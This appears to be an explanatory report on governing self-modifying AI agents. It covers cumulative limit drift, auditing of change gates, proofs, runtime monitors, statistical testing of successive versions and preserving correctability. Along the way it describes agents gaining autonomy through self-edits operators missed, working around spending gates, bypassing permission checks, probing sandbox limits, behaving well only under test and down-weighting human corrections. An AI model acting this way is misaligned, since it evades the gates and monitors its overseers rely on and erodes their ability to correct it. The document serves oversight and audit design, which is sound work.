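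Restoring an earlier version of an agent cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as placing an order or sending an email. It should not refill the agent's budget either. If a purchasing agent has spent $400 of its $500 monthly budget and the company restores last week's version, the agent should still have only $100 left. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) treat a restored version as a new one that cannot reclaim authority already used.

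### Twenty acceptable changes

A gate that checks each change separately can let a system drift far from its original rules. Suppose the gate lets the purchasing agent raise its $500 limit by up to 10% per change. After n changes, the limit can reach 500 × 1.1ⁿ dollars.

| Changes | Monthly limit | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $550 | 1.1 |
| 5 | $805 | 1.6 |
| 10 | $1,297 | 2.6 |
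| 20 | $3,364 | 6.7 |

All 20 changes pass, and a reviewer who sees only the last one sees a modest increase from $3,058 to $3,364. Smaller steps only delay the problem. At 1% per change, the limit passes $3,364 after 192 changes, which an agent making ten a day would reach in less than three weeks. The steps grow as the limit rises, and nothing stops them, whereas steps under the nuclear industry's rule for small changes shrink as the margin does.

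The gate therefore needs a second test that measures the total change from the original baseline. If the company allows a total increase of 20%, the limit can never exceed $600. The first change, to $550, passes both tests. The second, to $605, passes the 10% test but fails the 20% test, so the gate rejects it.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar ceiling for an agent's powers in general. The user sets the ceiling when granting the authority. Evidence of good performance can raise the agent's working limit up to that ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself, partly because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success.

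A ceiling for each agent is not enough if agents can copy themselves, because two copies that each respect a $600 ceiling can together spend $1,200. Zhu and Wang keep a ledger outside the agents that divides the original allowance among the copies. They tested it with one modified editing tool from a Darwin Gödel Machine, and the ledger made the intended decision in all 32 prepared cases. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the ledger, so an agent with a company credit card number could still spend outside it.

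Gradual changes in an agent's behaviour are harder to measure than gradual changes in a dollar amount. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes an agent that was allowed to edit its self-description and did so for 30 days. Its changes built on one another and consistently gave it more autonomy, and its operator did not know about most of them until the agent itself compared the versions. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates why someone should compare the latest version with the first.

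For abilities that a test can score, Lonkar compares each proposal with a fixed reference version instead of the previous version. Developers eventually have to replace the reference because the agent's work changes. Lonkar then requires a "bridge test" between the old and new references and adds up the losses, so whoever approves the next replacement can see the total.

### What an external auditor would examine

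An external auditor cannot study thousands of changes in detail but can test the gate, much as a financial auditor tests the controls over program changes. The most direct test is to submit changes that the gate should reject, such as one that raises the spending limit to $700 or switches off the log. Similarly, Soni deliberately breaks a model of the system and confirms that the checker finds the fault.

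The auditor would then list every account and key that can alter the agent's instructions, its memory, the gate, the log or the held-out tests. The agent should be unable to use any of them, even indirectly. A coding agent with an administrator's password can rewrite the gate, even if the design documents describe the gate as protected. Agents may also get around a gate without changing it. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not trying to do so and offer no defence against one that stores a rule somewhere else. An auditor can detect unapproved edits by comparing the hash of the live instructions with that of the last approved version, but must also look for instructions hidden in ordinary notes and files.

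An auditor can check a random sample of accepted changes to see whether the gate followed its procedure. But even if all 59 changes in a sample are sound, almost 100 of the 2,000 accepted changes could plausibly be bad, and a single bad change may remove a safeguard. The auditor should therefore read every change that loosened a constraint and sample only the rest.

Refused changes deserve as much attention as accepted ones. Suppose the gate refuses ten attempts to raise the spending limit, then accepts an instruction to split large orders between two months. Each decision might follow the rules, but together they suggest that the agent is working around the limit. If the gate refuses nothing for a year, the agent may have proposed nothing objectionable, or the gate may be accepting everything. The auditor's planted changes help to show which.

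Nidus lets agents try a change on a temporary copy, and failed trials do not count against them. This helps an honest agent repair its proposal, but it also lets an agent probe the limits of the rules, so an auditor should ask for a log of these trials.

### Changes in the weights

These checks work best when a reviewer can read what changed. If an agent retrains its own model, the log can record the training data, the approval and the hashes of the old and new weights. But nobody can read the change itself, and the checker can't compare it with the protected core, because no particular set of weights is known to hold a rule such as "ask before deleting files". A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them in minutes, but finding out that they need to be restored is harder.

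Reading the training data can miss traits that a model will learn from it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), cites research in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not visibly contain it. The survey also describes a possible case in which a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, stores it as a reusable skill and gets high scores for the work. A later model that trains on this work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill would not remove the shortcut from that model.

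That leaves tests of behaviour, which small samples and evaluation awareness both weaken. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the gate that Tayebati and colleagues built avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed. A company could adopt the same restriction and treat any retrained model as a new system that needs a full assessment. It would give up a powerful way for the system to learn, which a competitor might keep using. But an auditor can easily verify the restriction by comparing hashes of the weights, which shows whether they have changed even when nobody can tell what the change means.

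## Proofs, monitors and repeated tests for a system that keeps changing

An auditor can compare hashes to confirm that an agent has the same weights as last month. But the agent may have rewritten its instructions many times since then, and may keep rewriting them. Nobody can test versions that don't exist yet, so a guarantee about them has to rest on something all the versions share, such as the mechanism that controls which changes take effect, or on a check that someone repeats for each version.

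### Proof by induction

Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many cases by induction. They show that the statement is true of the first case, and that if it is true of any case, it is true of the next. The same reasoning works for a self-revising system. If a property holds at the start and every permitted change preserves it, the property holds after any number of changes. Computer scientists call such a property an inductive invariant.

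The purchasing agent starts with a $500 monthly limit, and its gate refuses any limit above $600. The starting limit satisfies the property "at most $600", and the gate allows only changes that preserve it, so the limit will still be at most $600 after a million changes. The auditor has to examine only the starting value and the gate.

This argument has a gap because it assumes that the gate stays the same. Suppose a permitted change lets the agent edit the gate's settings. The limit is still $500 after that change, which is within the $600 maximum, but the next change could raise it to $5,000. The auditor therefore has to prove both that the limit is at most $600 and that the agent cannot alter the gate. The second condition makes the proof harder, but it also shows that the protected core must include the gate and its settings.

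Soni took a related but weaker approach. After building a system with six safety invariants, Soni re-ran the original checks at each of six later releases and recorded whether the invariants still held without modification. One release added a capability and needed no new invariant. Re-running the checks can establish that a release has the required properties, but not that the next one will. Induction also covers future releases, provided that someone can prove the process never produces a bad one.

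### Changes that come with a proof

A gate can enforce a spending limit by comparing two numbers, but to judge a change to program code it has to establish what the code will do, which may be very hard. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed moving this work to whoever supplies the code. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient then runs a short program to check that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof is about the program supplied.

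Finding a proof can take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. This makes the method attractive for code written by AI. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend the same division of labour, in which an AI model may propose both a program and its proof while engineers trust the safety rule and the checker.

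*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that proves theorems and can rewrite its own tools and working methods. A theorem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts the proof, so the agent cannot raise its score by falsely reporting success. But Lean does not check the agent's changes to itself, so a new working method could waste money or leak data and still produce valid proofs.

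Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, requires a proof about each change it makes to itself. The machine starts with a formal description of its code, its hardware, its environment and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. One part of the machine searches for a proof that making a particular change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

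The machine can use probabilities to reason about uncertain environments. According to Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the difficulty is modelling a complex learning system adequately and then proving something about it. Proving that a change increases utility also doesn't prove that the change is safe. If the utility function counted only completed orders, the machine might correctly prove that it should remove a step where a person approves them.

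### Why no gate can be right about every change

Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides how every possible program will behave. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a program that shows how a gate, which accepts or rejects proposed new versions, can fail. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a new version counts as an improvement if it outputs 1. An agent proposes a version that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts the code and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a change that improves nothing or rejects a real improvement.

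Someone can construct such a program for any automatic gate that always reaches a decision. Adding randomness does not help, because even a randomized gate cannot keep its chance of error below a third for every possible change. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the program harder to find, but it still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

It also allows a gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof. As long as its logic is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it always misses infinitely many real improvements. How much this matters depends on the property being proved. Proofs about a spending limit are easy, so the gate would block few useful changes. But requiring proofs of better coding would have blocked most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress.

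*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues for the much broader conclusion that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. Its main theorem concerns a fixed procedure that modifies programs and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the procedure preserves that program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

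The broader conclusion does not follow from this theorem. A result may still be provable for a particular program even if no single method works for all programs. For example, no general method can decide whether programs eventually stop, but a program that only prints one line clearly does. The purchasing agent is a counterexample to the paper's claim, because it can rewrite its instructions and keep changing its behaviour forever while its limit provably never exceeds $600.

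Gumbau Mezquita concedes part of this later in the paper. If engineers restrict a system to a small, fixed set of changes, the theorem "simply does not apply", although the system loses some ability to improve itself. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a restricted system isn't general, because the paper defines generality partly as unrestricted self-modification. That reply would limit the paper's conclusion to systems that nobody has to build.

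The paper also argues that AI supervisors cannot solve the problem, since a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and is therefore just as hard to verify. This claim is too strong, because in proof-carrying code a short checker that never changes can verify a proof that it could not have found.

Another result in the paper is more useful to auditors. For any verifier that examines only a finite number of a system's behaviours, there is a series of versions that pass every test but misbehave elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. The result does not apply to a verifier that reads the code or a proof, since a proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

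### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

A different problem arises when an agent acts only on actions its logic proves safe, and it considers handing over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general principle that any action the logic proves safe really is safe.

People who rely on a proof assume something like "if this statement has a proof, then it is true." Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, shows that a logic strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about its own proofs only for statements that it can already prove. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions was safe, which would leave the successor nothing to decide. A logic that could prove the principle for every statement could also prove false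 statements, so its proofs would be worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this obstacle in 2013 for "tiling agents", which build successors similar to themselves. An agent can partly solve the problem by giving its successor a weaker logic, which the agent's own stronger logic can prove reliable. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, so this method does not suit an open-ended series of successors.

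A fixed checker outside the agent avoids the problem. The engineers decide on their own grounds to trust the checker's logic, so the agent never has to prove it reliable. They could let the agent propose a faster checker if it proved that the new one accepts nothing the old one would refuse. Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from proving this, since it is an ordinary claim about two programs. But if the agent proposes adopting a stronger logic, people have to decide whether to trust that logic.

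### Stating the property

A proof covers only the property someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues call this the "specification bottleneck". Instructions such as "maintain a safe distance" have no precise meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and the sensor uncertainty. For the purchasing agent, "never spend more than $600 a month" is easy to state formally, but "never buy anything the company doesn't need" is not. An AI model can draft a formal version, but the draft may leave out an exception everybody took for granted.

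Developers often replace a property they cannot state with a score they can measure. Moser and colleagues show how the score and the property can diverge even if the gate always measures the score correctly. Suppose a gate tests a system on 20 tasks with a time limit. The first version solves all 20, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each revision then makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. After ten revisions, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. This can happen without the agent trying to deceive anyone. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

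### A monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers can sometimes guarantee a result without proving anything about the part of the system that changes. They can add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the system as it runs and can stop it or switch to a safe fallback. In a design called Simplex, a sophisticated controller normally runs the system. If the monitor detects that continuing might break a safety condition, it transfers control to a much simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. A variant called shielding blocks or alters individual actions and leaves the sophisticated controller in charge.

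The driverless warehouse shuttle could use such a monitor. Suppose its top speed is 2 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor checks for obstacles every tenth of a second, and the brakes take another tenth to respond. The shuttle can travel 0.4 metres in those two tenths of a second, so the monitor has to apply the brakes when an obstacle is 2.4 metres away. If it does, the shuttle will never hit a stationary obstacle.

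This argument doesn't depend on how the shuttle chooses its route, so it still holds when the route-planning software is revised. It does assume that the software cannot alter the monitor, that the brakes work as specified and that the sensor detects every obstacle. The shuttle could still hit a person who kneels below the sensor's beam or steps out a metre ahead.

The fallback must also be safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. Its safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it when radiation passes a higher one. Halting suits a robot that people can retrieve later, but a drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may do more damage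 than one that finishes.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check some properties because they depend on hidden facts or future events, or take too long to calculate. Many of the harms people fear from AI agents are of this kind. A monitor can block a payment above a limit before the money leaves the account, but it would struggle to detect a deliberate weakness in otherwise good code, or a secret that an agent leaks in small pieces over a hundred harmless-looking messages. Developers can use another AI model to look for these harms, but its results are uncertain, and it may detect a harm only after the agent has acted.

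### A hundred versions, a hundred tests

The auditor has to test each version for properties that neither a proof nor a monitor can cover. The chance that at least one unsafe version passes by luck grows with every test, as it does with repeated updates to a medical device. If 100 unsafe versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

The auditor can limit the total by making each test stricter than the last. Version k gets an error allowance of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first version, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the auditor adds up the allowances, and the total for n versions is

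0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)).

This never reaches 5%, however many versions there are. The chance that any unsafe version passes cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the versions tend to fail in the same ways.

Suppose a version is unsafe if it fails at least 1% of the time, and passes only if it fails none of its trials. Each later version then needs more trials.

| Version | Error allowance | Clean trials needed | Chance that a version with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
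|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 766 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,216 | 30% |

Without this correction, the auditor would need 299 trials per version. With it, the hundredth test needs about four times as many, and the total for all 100 versions rises from 29,900 trials to about 103,000. The last column shows that the correction also affects good versions. A version that fails only once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the limit, would usually be rejected at the hundredth test.

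Later versions also need larger tests. If the auditor can run only 1,000 trials per version, no version after the 33rd can pass, however good it is. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, a system with a finite total error allowance will accept only a finite number of changes.

Their Statistical Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and can use the same shrinking allowances. It sets aside the allowance before any results are available, and a failed or interrupted test still uses it up. Otherwise the agent could abandon tests that were going badly and start again with the same allowance. The evaluator, the test data and the record of allowances are part of the protected core.

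Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 changes to the settings of a numerical calculation. In 76.5% of the series, a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes, and its final settings solved 77.7% of tasks, compared with 75.8% for the quick check, but it used almost nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each change did just as well with fewer comparisons.

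The shrinking allowances made more difference in another set of simulations. With them, 0.15% to 0.20% of series contained a mistake, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with the ordinary test. But nearly all the mistakes they prevented involved changes that had no effect, and the system performed worse in the end because it refused more good changes. The extra strictness is therefore worthwhile mainly when a single bad change could do serious harm.

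For less dangerous changes, an auditor may prefer to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested this approach on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. When the system accepted every change with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of accepted changes made the system worse. Their method reduced this to 2.78% and also produced a higher average final score than the other statistical gates they tried. That is a good result if a bad change only slightly reduces accuracy. But at that rate, about 28 of every 1,000 accepted changes would still be bad, and one of them might remove a safeguard.

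An average score can also hide a loss in one type of task. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had language models repeatedly edit a prompt for several types of reasoning problem. In 13 of 30 runs without a fixed reference for each type, some version lost ability at one type while the average rose. The loss was never visible in the final version, so an auditor who tested only that version would have missed it. No such loss occurred in 30 runs that compared each type with its starting or best level so far.

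Hamm and Zhang also prove a limit on the loss. Suppose a gate lets the measured score for each type fall at most 5 points below its starting level, and every measurement is accurate to within 2 points. Then no type's true score can fall more than 9 points below where it started, however many changes the gate allows.

### Tests that an auditor can stop at any time

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of trials in advance. An auditor who instead checks the results after every trial, and stops as soon as they look good, gives a bad version of the system many chances to pass. Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid under this kind of repeated checking, and they are easiest to understand as bets.

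Suppose the auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a version fails at least 1% of the time. Each success multiplies the money by 1.00505, and each failure halves it. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 1,

so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches $20 to 1 in 20, no matter how long the auditor continues. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

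A version with no failures passes after 595 trials, about twice as many as in the ordinary test. But a failure doesn't end the test, and about 138 further successes can make up for it. The method also works with shrinking allowances. Version 10 has an allowance of 1 in 2,200, so the auditor's money has to reach $2,200.

Statisticians call the running total an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that it stays valid even if the decision to stop testing depends on all the evidence so far. *PACE* (2026) applies such a test to agents that edit themselves. In one experiment with a single real improvement to find, the test accepted that improvement and nothing else at every setting. A rule that accepted any higher score was wrong about 33% to 53% of the changes it adopted.

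These guarantees assume that the trials represent later use, which may no longer be true once an agent changes itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a test of this kind with shrinking allowances and a correction for changes that alter the situations the agent meets. The paper does not prove that the combination is safe, because an agent that chooses its own proposals may exploit whatever error the tests allow. No betting scheme corrects for evaluation awareness either, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass every time.

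### Safety cases that change with the data

Tests before release cannot show whether the assumptions in a safety case stay true afterwards. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking claims in the safety case to monitors. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a chosen threshold such as 95%, someone has to review the claim again. After a change to the system, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and gather new evidence where needed. So far, the researchers have built only the part used before release.

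In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) tested the updating step in a driving simulator. Their safety case included a claim about software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. They divided confidence in the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. During the simulation, a monitor counted the frames in which the software missed at least half the nearby cones, and updated the confidence values after every ten frames.

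Simply adding the new results to the old would make the safety case very slow to react. Nine good results and one bad one would move the rate only from 95.66% to 95.63%. Herd and Heinemann therefore let belief rise gradually when there are no violations, but shift some belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs. In the simulation, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly, while a drive without violations strengthened it. A short night drive left more uncertainty because it provided little data.

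The method responds as its designers intended, but they did not test whether it would help prevent accidents. They also chose the penalty for a violation, so the resulting number is not an ordinary probability that the claim is true. The simulator gave the monitor the position of every cone. On a real road, software that misses a cone usually doesn't detect the error, so the monitor would need another source, such as a second sensor or people who review recordings.

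For a self-revising system, the safety case would also have to record which version produced each piece of data. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as evidence gets older. A gate could also increase the uncertainty whenever it accepted a change, by an amount that depended on what the change affected.

### Whether people can still correct a later version

All these tests measure the current version of the system. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, object that a self-modifying system can behave well now and still become harder to correct later. They describe a system that learns from success at its tasks and from human corrections. If it gradually gives the corrections less weight, it may keep improving at its tasks and pass every test of its behaviour. People discover the problem only when they try to correct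 the system and its behaviour barely changes.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore want developers to preserve "teachability", meaning the system can still learn from corrections after any permitted series of changes. Among other measures, they propose giving the system a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. An auditor should include new cases in such a test, because a system might memorise the corrected examples without changing its behaviour in other cases.

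The objection is correct about a single test, but a gate can require a new test before each version takes effect, so today's result doesn't need to cover tomorrow's version. Like any other test, a test of teachability measures only the current version, but it has the advantage of checking whether people could fix a problem that the other tests missed.

Developers can sometimes make correctability an inductive invariant. If an agent's weights are fixed and the protected core always lets authorised people stop the agent, replace its instructions and delete its memories, no permitted change can take those powers away. An auditor can verify this without predicting what the agent will write. The invariant does not guarantee that the model will follow the new instructions, so the auditor still has to test that. If the agent can retrain its own weights, people need to keep an earlier copy that they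 know they can correct and that the agent cannot alter or delete.
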